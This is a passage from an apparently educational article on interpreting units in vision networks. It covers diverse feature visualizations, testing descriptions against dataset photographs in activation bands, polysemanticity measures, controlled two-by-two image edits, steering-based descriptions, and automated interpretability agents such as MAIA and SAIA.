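The method tolerates some errors in the grouping. In a test on output classes, Görgün and colleagues added photographs from outside the class to the references and used CLIP to classify the finished pictures. CLIP chose the correct class for 66.6% of pictures when the references were clean, and for 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% with 5, 10 and 20 wrong photographs added. A few cars in a group of cats would therefore probably not ruin the picture of a cat, but the picture wouldn't show cars either.

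### Why the dog can stay in every picture

A varied batch can still suggest the wrong concept. For the ball unit, a joint search scores a pair of images that each show only a ball at $20 - \lambda$, and a pair where one image also includes a dog at $20 - 0.71\lambda$. The diversity term can therefore introduce a dog that a single search from noise would have left out. The equal activations of the two images in the second pair are a clue that the dog is irrelevant, but an analyst who looks only at the pictures may conclude that the unit responds to both balls and dogs.

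A strong image prior can remove even this clue. With the toy generator, whose prior adds about 2.2 to the score of a ball with a dog and 4.5 to that of a dog alone, the pairs compare as follows:

- two balls, each with a dog: $24.4 - \lambda$
- a ball alone and a ball with a dog: $22.2 - 0.71\lambda$
- a ball alone and a dog alone: $14.5$

Both images include the dog until $\lambda$ reaches about 7.5. Above about 10.9, one image shows only a dog, which doesn't activate the unit at all. The informative pair appears only between these values, and the analyst can't know them in advance. Checking the unit's activation on each image would at least show that the dog-only image is irrelevant.

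Searches that start from averages of clustered photographs have the same problem for a different reason. Of the 1,000 photographs that show a ball, 900 also show a dog. Clustering may split these by breed, background or whether the scene is indoors. Most of the starting averages will then contain something like a dog, and the search won't remove it. If the 100 photographs without a dog form their own cluster, one visualization in ten may show a ball alone, and it will be more informative than the other nine. If every photograph of a ball included a dog, no grouping could separate the two.

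Clustering can even turn the correlated concept into a separate facet. The supplement to *VITAL* lists the five main concepts that another method, CRAFT, found in ResNet-50 for the class "rabbit". They are the face, the ears and the fur, plus grass and a surface. A picture of grass in such a set doesn't show that the network uses grass to recognize rabbits.

Görgün and colleagues try to remove correlated concepts from a unit's visualization by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the unit's activation backward through the layers according to how much each earlier activation contributed. In one example, a neuron that detects ears had two strongly active inputs, one on the ears and one on the background. Only the input on the ears was relevant, and the weighting helped keep the background out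 of the visualization.

For the ball unit, an accurate relevance score for the dog would be zero, so the visualization would no longer have to match the dog. This is the most direct remedy among these methods, but it depends on accurate relevance scores. If the unit has learned to use the dog, relevance weighting should keep it. Neither variety nor relevance weighting can replace a test that changes the dog and leaves the ball alone.

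### How many images to make

In a joint search, the number of images and $\lambda$ have to be chosen together. For the cat-and-car unit, a search with two images produces the car only when $\lambda$ is above about 2.83. With three images, a third cat would resemble both of the others, and the car appears when $\lambda$ is above about 1.17. Much of this difference comes from the number of pairs, which rises from one to three. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images, so a value of $\lambda$ that works for two images may be far too large for nine.

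Using too many images or too large a $\lambda$ produces pictures that don't excite the unit. Suppose three images show a cat, a car and a cat on grass. The third still resembles the first, so if $\lambda$ is above about 14.1, the batch scores higher when the third image shows only grass, which has an activation of zero. The analyst should discard such an image, and lower $\lambda$ if there are several.

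When a search starts from clusters of photographs, using too many clusters does less harm than using too few. If two clusters both contain cats, the analyst gets two similar pictures and wastes only some computing time. If one cluster contains both cats and cars, its average may blend them, or the search may drop the cars. Each of Nguyen's starting averages uses 15 photographs, so the algorithm may miss a facet with fewer than that, which is less than 1.5% of a set of 1,000.

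*VITAL* needs more photographs per picture but can work with few. In the test with CLIP, 57.6% of pictures were recognized correctly with 5 reference photographs, 62.4% with 10, 66.6% with 50 and 65.7% with 100. An analyst who has few photographs of a suspected facet can therefore still try to visualize it.

Cadena and colleagues show six images per unit and Nguyen makes ten, and either number is a reasonable start. The analyst can then double the number and see whether a new kind of object appears that still excites the unit strongly. If the new images differ only in background, color or pose, making more with the same settings is unlikely to help. Changing the settings is then more useful, for example by comparing the images in another layer, filtering the diversity term by the gradient, or including photographs with lower activations.

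## Comparing visualizations with dataset examples

However many visualizations an analyst makes, each is only a guess about how the unit treats ordinary images, and photographs are the quickest way to test that guess. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset also shows what excites a unit moderately or weakly, whereas optimization generally produces only the extremes. The article doesn't set out a procedure for using this range, but a simple one has six steps:

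1. Before looking at any photographs, write down a prediction based on the visualizations. It should cover what won't excite the unit as well as what will, for example "photographs with a cat face will have activations above 5, and all others won't".
2. Run the network on the whole collection and record the unit's activation for every photograph.
3. Look at the photographs with the highest activations.
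4. Divide the range from the highest activation down to zero into bands, and draw the same number of photographs at random from each band. Include some with an activation of zero.
5. Shuffle these photographs, hide their activations, and mark whether the prediction calls for a strong or a weak activation in each case.
6. Reveal the activations and count the contradictions in each band.

The prediction has to come first because someone who has already seen the photographs can usually find a description that fits them. Hiding the activations also helps, because a judge who knows that a photograph activates the "cat" unit may see a cat in a blurry corner.

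The bands should cover equal ranges of activation, not equal numbers of photographs. Only 5% of the photographs in the toy collection activate the cat-and-car unit, so if each band held a tenth of the collection, nine of the ten bands would contain only photographs with zero activation.

### How a band from 7 to 9 finds the cars

The best picture for the cat-and-car unit, $\max(10c, 8v)$, shows a cat, so suppose the analyst makes the prediction in step 1. Nine photographs from each band then give this result:

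| Activation | Photographs in the band | What nine of them show | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 1,000 | Nine cats | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 4,000 | Nine cars | 9 |
| Above 0 but below 7 | 0 | | |
| 0 | 95,000 | Neither cats nor cars | 0 |

The top photographs all match the prediction, but the next band contradicts it every time. Sampling from bands is also more efficient than sampling at random, because nine photographs drawn at random from all 100,000 include a car only 31% of the time.

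Real bands are more mixed, since a small or half-hidden cat may excite the unit about as much as a car does. If cars make up a share $q$ of a band, a sample of $n$ photographs has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of including none. With nine photographs, that chance is 1% if cars make up 40% of the band and 39% if they make up 10%. For a 95% chance of finding a facet that makes up 5% of the band, the analyst needs 59 photographs.

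The number of photographs in each band also matters. Half of the 18 strongly activating photographs in the table show cars, but the band with the cars contains four times as many photographs as the band with the cats, so the sample understates how often cars activate the unit.

### What a contradiction means

If a unit responds strongly to something that isn't in its visualizations, it probably has another facet. Nine photographs of cars are enough to establish this, though a single odd photograph isn't. The analyst can then find more photographs labeled as cars, without selecting them by activation. If most of them excite the unit, its description should include cars.

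The analyst should first rule out two other explanations. The predicted concept may be present but easy to overlook, and cropping each photograph to the region where the unit is most active makes it easier to spot. In late layers, though, the cause may lie outside that region, as with the spilled pills that Han and colleagues traced. The prediction may also have been too narrow. If a spoon excites a unit thought to detect dog fur, the unit probably responds to a texture, so the analyst should widen the description instead of adding "spoons" to it.

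If a visualization shows a concept that doesn't excite the unit in photographs, the concept is probably either something that often appears with the real cause or an artefact of the search. For example, a visualization of the ball unit might show a ball with a dog, leading the analyst to predict that dogs excite the unit. Of the 9,900 photographs with a dog, 9,000 have an activation of zero, so if the analyst chose nine of them at random, about eight would contradict the prediction. Choosing photographs by content is more reliable here than relying on a dog to appear in a sample from the band at zero.

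The photographs that activate the unit help distinguish a correlated concept from an artefact of the visualization. Dogs appear in 90% of these photographs, so the dog is a correlated concept. Stray eyes that a diversity term has added to a visualization may not be common in the photographs.

A concept may belong in the description even if some photographs containing it don't excite the unit. The unit may respond to the concept only at a certain size or position, like the unit Cadena and colleagues describe that responds to a circle only in the lower half of its field of view. It may also respond only when a second concept is present. The analyst should therefore check whether the photographs that excite the unit differ from the others in ways like these.

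Bands can also reveal a weak dependence that a split into "strong" and "weak" would hide. If the unit's activation is $10b + 3d$, it is 3 for photographs with only a dog, 10 for those with only a ball, and 13 for those with both. If photographs with only a dog consistently fall in a low band above zero, this suggests that the unit depends weakly on dogs. However, these photographs may also share grass or fur-like textures, so only a controlled change to the image can confirm that the dog is responsible.

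### Unrelated concepts or facets of one

After sorting the photographs into groups, the analyst has to decide whether the groups show a single concept. It is easy to invent a description that covers both groups, so the description should also predict which other images excite the unit. Suppose someone proposes that the cat-and-car unit responds to two round, shiny things side by side. Owls' eyes and pairs of polished doorknobs should then excite it too. If they don't, "cat faces and car fronts" is the better description. Photographs that vary continuously from one group to the other, such as peppers in every shade from green to red, are evidence for a single concept.

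Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to measure how clearly a unit's responses split into different concepts. For each channel they take the 50 image patches with the highest activations and use CLIP to turn each patch into 512 numbers. They then sort the patches into two to five groups with $k$-means. The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores for these groups:

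- *Separation* ($S$) is high when patches are close to their own group and far from the others. If $a$ is a patch's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the patch scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, this is 0.67. $S$ is the average over all patches, for whichever number of groups makes it highest.
- *Agreement with labels* ($Q$) measures how well the groups match the class labels of the photographs. It is the normalized mutual information $2I(y;l)/(H(y)+H(l))$, where $y$ stands for the labels and $l$ for the groups, $I$ measures how much one tells about the other, and $H$ measures how varied each is. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are independent.
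- *Distinctness* ($D$) measures how clearly a group has one name. CLIP compares the group's average with 1,602 short texts, and the score is the gap between the best match and the second best, averaged over the groups.

All three scores can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore compute each score for 20 randomized versions of the data as well, and take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the results. For $S$, the calibrated score is

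$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S - \mu_S)/(\sigma_S + \epsilon)}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and one far above it approaches 1. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a channel at chance level on all three gets 0.125, and a channel needs good scores on all three to come close to 1.

The randomization for $Q$ shuffles which patch belongs to which group, and the one for $D$ uses unrelated or shuffled texts. For $S$, Gupta and Kumar apply the same random rotation to all the patches' CLIP vectors. But a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it can't remove any groups, and $\hat{S}$ should stay near 0.5 for every channel. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which $\hat{S}$ alone perfectly separates real channels from randomized ones in one layer.

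They tested the index on ResNet-50. A real channel had a higher index than a randomized one 98.7% of the time in the last block of layers and 94.0% of the time in the block before it, compared with 50% by chance. (One sentence in the paper gives 59.9% for the last block, but the table and the introduction agree on about 99%.) One channel with a high index split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage. A channel that consistently responded to dog faces had a lower index.

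These figures show that the groups aren't random, but not that they are unrelated. If a unit's patches split into tabby cats and Persian cats, which are different classes, $Q$ would be high although both groups show cats. $D$ doesn't detect this overlap, because it scores how easy each group is to name and doesn't compare the names. The index was also higher in the last block than in the one before it, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as growing polysemanticity. Part of the increase may reflect that later layers respond to objects with names.

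The ranking of channels is also unstable. A ranking based on 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking based on 50, and scores for $D$ from two different text encoders had a correlation of 0.21. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index may miss responses at moderate activations. For example, all 50 patches for the cat-and-car unit would show cats. The index is useful for choosing which channels to inspect first, but a low value is not evidence that a channel has only one meaning.

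To test causation in ten channels with a high index, they replaced the most active patch in an image with another. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the channel's other group lowered it. Some decrease is expected, since replacing a cat with a car lowers the toy unit's activation from 10 to 8. But a decrease as large as the one caused by an unrelated patch would suggest that the second group doesn't excite the channel on its own.

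### Sorting photographs by what causes the response

Instead of asking how similar the photographs look, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, ask which units in the layer below cause the response. For unit $k$ and a unit $i$ in the layer below, they compute

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations. $R_i$ is large if unit $i$ is active and a change in it would affect unit $k$. They calculate these contributions for the 100 photographs that excite the unit most and use $k$-means to sort the photographs into groups with similar contributions. Each group then counts as a separate "virtual" neuron, and a new photograph belongs to whichever group it is closest to.

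Suppose the layer below the cat-and-car unit has one unit each for cats, cars and grass. A cat on grass produces the activations $(1,0,1)$ and a car on grass produces $(0,1,1)$, but their contributions to the cat-and-car unit are $(10,0,0)$ and $(0,8,0)$. Grass drops out of the contributions because it doesn't affect that unit, just as it did when the diversity term used the gradient. Dreyer and colleagues give a real example, a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Some of its photographs also contain airplanes or boats, which make the photographs' activations look more different than they should.

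They applied the method to the layer before the output in three ResNets. In ResNet-50, it separated one neuron's photographs into a group of printed letters and a group of orcas, and another neuron's into a group of badgers and a group of ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. When they used CLIP to group the cropped photographs for each of the 2,048 neurons, the photographs for a few hundred neurons split clearly into two groups, and most of the other neurons seemed to have one meaning. Groups based on contributions were more distinct, as measured with CLIP, than groups based on activations.

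However, CLIP's groupings don't always match the network's. One neuron responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP put them in separate groups, although the network seems to treat them as the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate photographs that look different or photographs that the model treats differently. Separating them by how the model treats them seems more useful for describing a unit, since "triangular shapes" also predicts what else will activate it.

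A shared cause in the layer below is good evidence that a unit represents one concept, unless the lower unit is itself polysemantic. But different causes don't prove that the concepts are unrelated. For example, a unit for grocery stores probably relies on some units for rows of fruit and on others for shop fronts. PURE can therefore find facets, but the analyst still has to decide whether they belong together.

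The method is also limited by its 100 photographs, which for the cat-and-car unit would all show cats. The calculation doesn't require top photographs, so the analyst can apply it to photographs from every band. The number of groups also matters, because two groups failed to separate the meanings of neurons that seemed to have three.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits up the responses of neurons in language models in a similar way. Its program drafts an explanation from the texts that activate a neuron most, breaks it into simple conditions and groups the similar ones. It then revises each group's description according to how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. On average, it found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Without the revisions, the prediction score was roughly 0.05 to 0.10 lower.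 Because the program starts from the texts that activate a neuron most, it can miss a facet that activates the neuron less.

### How much photographs help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people learn more about a unit from photographs or from synthetic images. Participants saw images that most excite a GoogLeNet channel and, in most versions of the test, images that least excite it. These reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose the one they thought excited it strongly.

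| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One highest only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants with no reference images performed close to chance. Those who saw photographs were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially readable visualizations made no significant difference. A single optimized image (last row) gave people only a modest advantage over guessing, which is a reason to be cautious about showing one on its own.

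The new photographs came from the same extreme of the unit's activation as the reference photographs, which might seem to bias the comparison against synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how a unit responds to natural images. That is reasonable, but a test with such extreme photographs still can't reveal a facet that an explanation leaves out.

In the later experiment with covered patches, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, photographs lost their advantage over synthetic images. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other references, and 60% with no references. Top photographs seem to be better than synthetic images for recognizing similar photographs, but not for working out which part of a photograph matters. One reason may be that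 some objects often appear together. If a dog appears beside every ball, it helps people recognize similar photographs but makes it harder to tell which object the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network tested with both. With photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and larger or more recent networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

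They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between came from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. In the toy collection, the cats end and the cars begin at about this percentile, so someone who had seen only cats would have to guess.

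The test would be unfair if the harder photographs showed a different kind of behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that they do, because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. But a smooth distribution can still contain several facets. If the number of cat photographs falls steadily up to an activation of 10 and the number of car photographs falls steadily up to 8, their total falls steadily too. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from missing facets, although it could also mean that people misjudge weaker versions of the same concept.

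Newer synthetic images may do better. In a study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people found that *VITAL*'s pictures matched reference photographs better than pictures from Fel and colleagues' method did. This result ranks synthetic methods against one another, but it doesn't show whether people would be as accurate with *VITAL*'s pictures as they are with photographs.

### What the collection leaves out

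A collection can't reveal a response to something it doesn't contain. If the analyst tests the cat-and-car unit on photographs from an animal shelter, the examples in every band will fit the label "cat faces". On photographs from a traffic camera, the same unit looks like a detector for car fronts. The highest activation is 10 on the shelter photographs and 8 on the traffic photographs. The lower maximum suggests that the traffic photographs are missing something, but the shelter activations give no similar sign that cars are missing.

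In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection on its own suggested a simple and convincing description of the neuron.

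To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. They didn't know whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those with random sentences. The patterns in random sentences suggest that each collection favors certain topics. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

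Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences do too. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a collection tend to resemble one another even if the neuron doesn't track what they share. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The annotators often disagreed about whether a set had a pattern, and some found patterns much more readily than others.

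The second cause is particularly troubling for anyone who relies on top examples, because those examples can show a clear pattern that the unit doesn't track. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some more general relationships. Within any single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four collections.

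They studied whole sentences in one language model, so their numbers don't apply to image networks. Their advice to test a description on several collections still applies, and following it takes little extra work because the analyst can reuse the prediction and the bands. It also helps to add a few sets of random photographs to the blind test. If the judge finds a common theme in those too, the themes in the other sets are weaker evidence.

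The new collections should contain different things from the first. More pet photographs would add little, but street scenes would reveal the unit's response to cars. Visualizations can help the analyst choose what to add. If a visualization shows something missing from the collection, the unit may still respond to it even though no photographs match, so the analyst should find photographs of it and measure the unit's response.

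## Changing one concept at a time to separate it from its companion

If every photograph of a ball in a collection also shows a dog, the photographs can't reveal which of the two excites a unit. To see why, write the unit's average activation as

$$y = m + \beta_b\,b + \beta_d\,d + \beta_{bd}\,bd$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the image shows a ball and 0 if it doesn't, and $d$ is defined the same way for a dog. The activation with neither is $m$, and the other three terms are the contributions of the ball, the dog and their combination. Every photograph in the collection shows either both or neither. If the average activation is 9.8 with both and 0.2 with neither, then $m = 0.2$ and the three contributions add up to 9.6. All of that could come from the ball, the dog or the combination, and adding more photographs of the same two kinds only makes the estimate of the total more precise. The analyst needs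 images that show one without the other.

### Four groups of images

The usual design is a two-by-two one, with four groups of images: both concepts, each one alone, and neither. Suppose the mean activations are 9.8 for both, 10.1 for a ball only, 0.3 for a dog only and 0.2 for neither. The effect of the ball is the difference it makes, averaged over images with and without a dog, and the effect of the dog works the same way:

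$$\text{ball: } \frac{(9.8 - 0.3) + (10.1 - 0.2)}{2} = 9.7 \qquad \text{dog: } \frac{(9.8 - 10.1) + (0.3 - 0.2)}{2} = -0.1$$

The interaction, $\beta_{bd}$ in the formula above, is the ball's effect with a dog present minus its effect without one. Here it is $(9.8 - 0.3) - (10.1 - 0.2) = -0.4$.

| Unit | Both | Ball only | Dog only | Neither | Ball's effect | Dog's effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
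| Responds to balls | 9.8 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Responds to balls and weakly to dogs | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Needs both | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Either is enough | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −9 |

"A dog with a ball" describes the unit that needs both concepts much better than "balls" or "dogs", because each concept alone produces an activation of only 1. The unit in the last row has the same two effects of 4.5, but it responds fully to either concept, so its description should be "balls or dogs". Only the interaction distinguishes these two units, so an analyst should always compute it.

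The images with neither the ball nor the dog are necessary, even though nobody expects them to excite the unit. If every picture was taken on a lawn, a unit that responds to lawns would have an activation of 9 in all four groups. Without the fourth group, its results would look the same as those of the unit for which either concept is enough. The images with neither should therefore resemble the others in everything except the ball and the dog.

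Small effects may be due to chance. If each group has 20 images whose activations have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.34$ for each effect and twice that, about 0.67, for the interaction. The dog's effect of −0.1 and the interaction of −0.4 are then too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an effect takes four times as many images.

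### Finding, covering, editing and generating

*Natural photographs* are the safest source, because they are the kind of image the description is meant to cover, but the analyst has to search for suitable ones. In the toy collection, only one ball photograph in ten shows no dog, so the analyst has to look at ten on average to find a ball alone. If the collection has no such photographs, it may be quickest to take some, for example of a dumbbell on the floor.

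With natural photographs, the groups may also differ in other ways. Suppose a unit responds to balls, and grass raises its activation by 2. If all the photographs with dogs were taken on lawns and all the others indoors, dogs will seem to add 2 even though they add nothing. Choosing photographs with similar settings for all four groups reduces this problem.

Covering part of a photograph takes almost no effort and leaves the rest unchanged. The analyst puts a plain patch over the dog, records the activation, and then does the same with the ball. However, a grey square on a lawn is itself an unusual object, and its edges may excite or inhibit the unit. As a control, the analyst puts a patch of the same size over the background. If the activation falls from 9.8 to 9.0 when the patch covers the dog and to 9.1 when it covers grass, only 0.1 of the drop is due to the dog. The shape of the patch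 matters too, because a round one that fits the ball exactly leaves a round outline.

*Editing* with a generative model gives more natural results. The analyst asks for the dog to become a cushion, and the program redraws that part of the photograph. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) reports that the editing program sometimes left the object in place, removed a different one, or changed too much or too little of the image. Asking it to replace an object worked better than asking it to remove one, but still failed occasionally. The replacement may itself excite the unit, so it is better to try several replacements.

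*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per edit. It shows a portrait in which a program was supposed to alter the smile but made a watermark more visible instead. Subtracting the original image from the edited one, pixel by pixel, reveals such mistakes quickly.

Generating images from text is the easiest way to get hundreds of examples, but the generator may add the companion concept back. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts for a person wearing a tie almost always produced a man. Shaham and colleagues had trouble generating a flagpole without a flag.

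Such errors distort the results. Suppose 30% of the images that should show only a dog also contain a ball. The ball unit's mean activation for that group rises from 0.3 to $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 9.8 = 3.15$, and the dog's effect rises from −0.1 to about 1.3. The analyst would conclude that dogs excite the unit slightly. To prevent this, someone should check what each image shows before seeing its activation, then sort the images by content instead of by prompt.

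Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, combine several of these sources on a large scale. They study regions of the human brain rather than units of a network, but face the same problem. For a concept such as surfing, they use a language model to list related concepts, such as a beach or a wave, and a generator to draw them. They also use an editing program to remove the surfing from pictures of surfers, and check the results with a vision-language model. A network that predicts brain scans from images then estimates how each location in the brain would respond.

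Across 260 concepts, over 70% of the brain representations that earlier methods had found through high activation failed this test, because related or edited images activated them about as much. That share may be somewhat too high. For each picture, Golbari and colleagues use whichever of up to ten edits has the highest predicted response, so one odd or failed edit can count against a location that does respond to the concept. Even so, the result suggests that high activation is often poor evidence for a label. It is unclear how far the percentage applies to artificial networks.

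### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

If feature visualizations isolate causes, people who have seen them should be able to predict what happens when someone covers part of a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using channels from nine layers of GoogLeNet. They prepared each question as follows:

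1. Take a photograph that excites the channel very strongly.
2. Place a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average color of the pixels beneath it, at every possible position and record the activation.
3. Keep two versions, the one with the lowest activation and the one with the highest.
4. Show a participant both versions beside nine reference images for the channel, and ask which version excites it more.

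The participant must work out what the reference images have in common, then choose the version that still shows it. Guessing is correct half the time. The analysis covers 250 crowdworkers who passed hidden attention checks, 50 for each kind of reference image. Each answered 18 main questions. The two first authors also answered every question, as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
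|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images optimized to differ from one another | 67% | 69% |
| Nine top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five top photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Top photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

For the crowdworkers, only the last row differs significantly from the others. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the small gain from references. Participants took about seven seconds per question with synthetic images and four with none, and the experts did only slightly better.

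Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Choosing the version that leaves the main object most visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the version whose patch covers the less varied pixels. A program that predicts where people look reached 61%. Always keeping the center visible gave 49%, no better than guessing.

People also agreed less with one another after seeing synthetic images (0.14) than after seeing photographs (0.33), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people read different things into the same visualization.

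People did well on one channel that apparently responded to yellow and black, but little better than chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two versions differed more in activation. The square patches also limit the test because they rarely fit the part of the photograph that matters.

An analyst who suspects a co-occurring concept faces a slightly different question from the one in the experiment. Often, the patch that lowers the activation least covers only background, so many of the experiment's questions probably didn't require choosing between two companions such as a ball and a dog. A harder test would cover the ball in one version and the dog in the other. Since people did poorly even on the easier questions, an analyst shouldn't rely on seeing the cause in a visualization. Covering the dog and recording the activation is faster than answering one of these questions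 and much more reliable.

### Describing a feature by switching it on

Ferrando and colleagues change the feature instead of the image. Their method, called steering, uses a vision-language model, in which an image encoder passes its activations to a language model. The encoder processes a plain white image, and at one layer the researchers add the feature's direction $w$ to the activations $h_j$ at every position $j$:

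$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha w$$

The researchers chose the strength, $\alpha$, using 500 other features. They then ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. Because the image is blank, any dog in the description can't have come from the image.

To compare descriptions, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw what each one named. They then measured how often such a picture excited the feature more than a random photograph did. Chance would be 0.5. The results for the middle layers of two encoders were:

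| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with steering | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images with heatmaps, plus steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is clearly worse than top images on this measure. It does about as well or slightly better on another, which compares where the feature is active in a photograph with the region the description picks out. Steering also became more accurate with larger language models. It requires no collection of photographs and only one short run of the model for each feature.

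The descriptions depend on the feature. When the researchers added random directions of the same length instead, the score fell from 0.691 to 0.439 on 1,000 Gemma 3 features. Pictures made from the resulting descriptions barely activated the features.

However, the language model can add content of its own. Given the white image without any steering, the largest version of Gemma 3, which Ferrando and colleagues used for their main results, described a bird in flight. The two smaller versions correctly described a blank. Before accepting a description that mentions a bird, an analyst should run the same prompt without steering and with a few random directions.

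Combining steering with top images gives the best scores but doesn't remove the confusion with companions. On the 300 features where the two methods disagreed most, adding steering only reduced the number of InternVL3's descriptions that named an animal from 125 to 117 with heatmaps and from 19 to 13 with masks. The scores don't fully reflect these errors, because a generator asked for a bird on a branch also draws the branch, which may be what activates the feature.

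Steering shows what description the language model generates from a feature, while the four groups of images in the two-by-two design show what activates the feature. A feature that responds only to balls could still produce a description of a dog playing if the language model associates balls with dogs. Steering is therefore best for suggesting which concepts to test. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions from top images tend to score better when steering produces a similar one, so features whose two descriptions differ are good candidates for a controlled test.

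### Agents that run the experiments

Testing thousands of units by hand takes too long, so researchers have built agents that choose the images, run the network and interpret the results. Shaham and colleagues' agent, MAIA, is a version of the vision-language model GPT-4V with a library of tools. It can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate images from text, edit images, and measure the unit's activation on any of them. It writes a short program for each experiment and revises its hypothesis based on the results. For instance, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child to test a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties.

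To test the accuracy of MAIA's descriptions, Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw a neuron's true description and chose the closer of two candidates. They chose MAIA's description 73% of the time over one from MILAN, a program that describes top photographs in a single step, and 53% of the time over one from human experts with the same tools as MAIA.

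In a further experiment, MAIA separated a concept from its companion well enough to improve a classifier's accuracy. Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognize four dog breeds in images where each breed usually appeared with a certain background. On test images with different pairings, the network's accuracy was 73.1%. The researchers picked 50 informative neurons, and from these MAIA selected 22 that it classified as responding to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier trained on these 22 reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 70.5% for 22 random ones.

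Li and colleagues developed a successor, SAIA, which tests its own conclusion. A language model writes ten prompts for images that should get a high score if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should get a low one. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA analyzes the failures and starts again. The researchers tested it on 130 artificial classifiers, each with a known dependence on something like color, background or a person's age. When the dependence was strong, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's descriptions about 60% of the time over those of three simpler methods, including a version without self-testing.

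They also built ten classifiers that depend on two attributes, matching the last two rows of the table of units above. SAIA found both attributes for four of the five classifiers that needed both, but for only one of the five where either was enough. The version without self-testing never found both. The samples are small, but Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because the agent stops once it has found one attribute that works.

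In one of its failures, SAIA described a classifier as responding most strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings, when the classifier responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach. This is a typical confusion between concepts that occur together, since traditional park benches are often made of wood. Images of a metal bench on a beach and a wooden bench in an office would have exposed the mistake.

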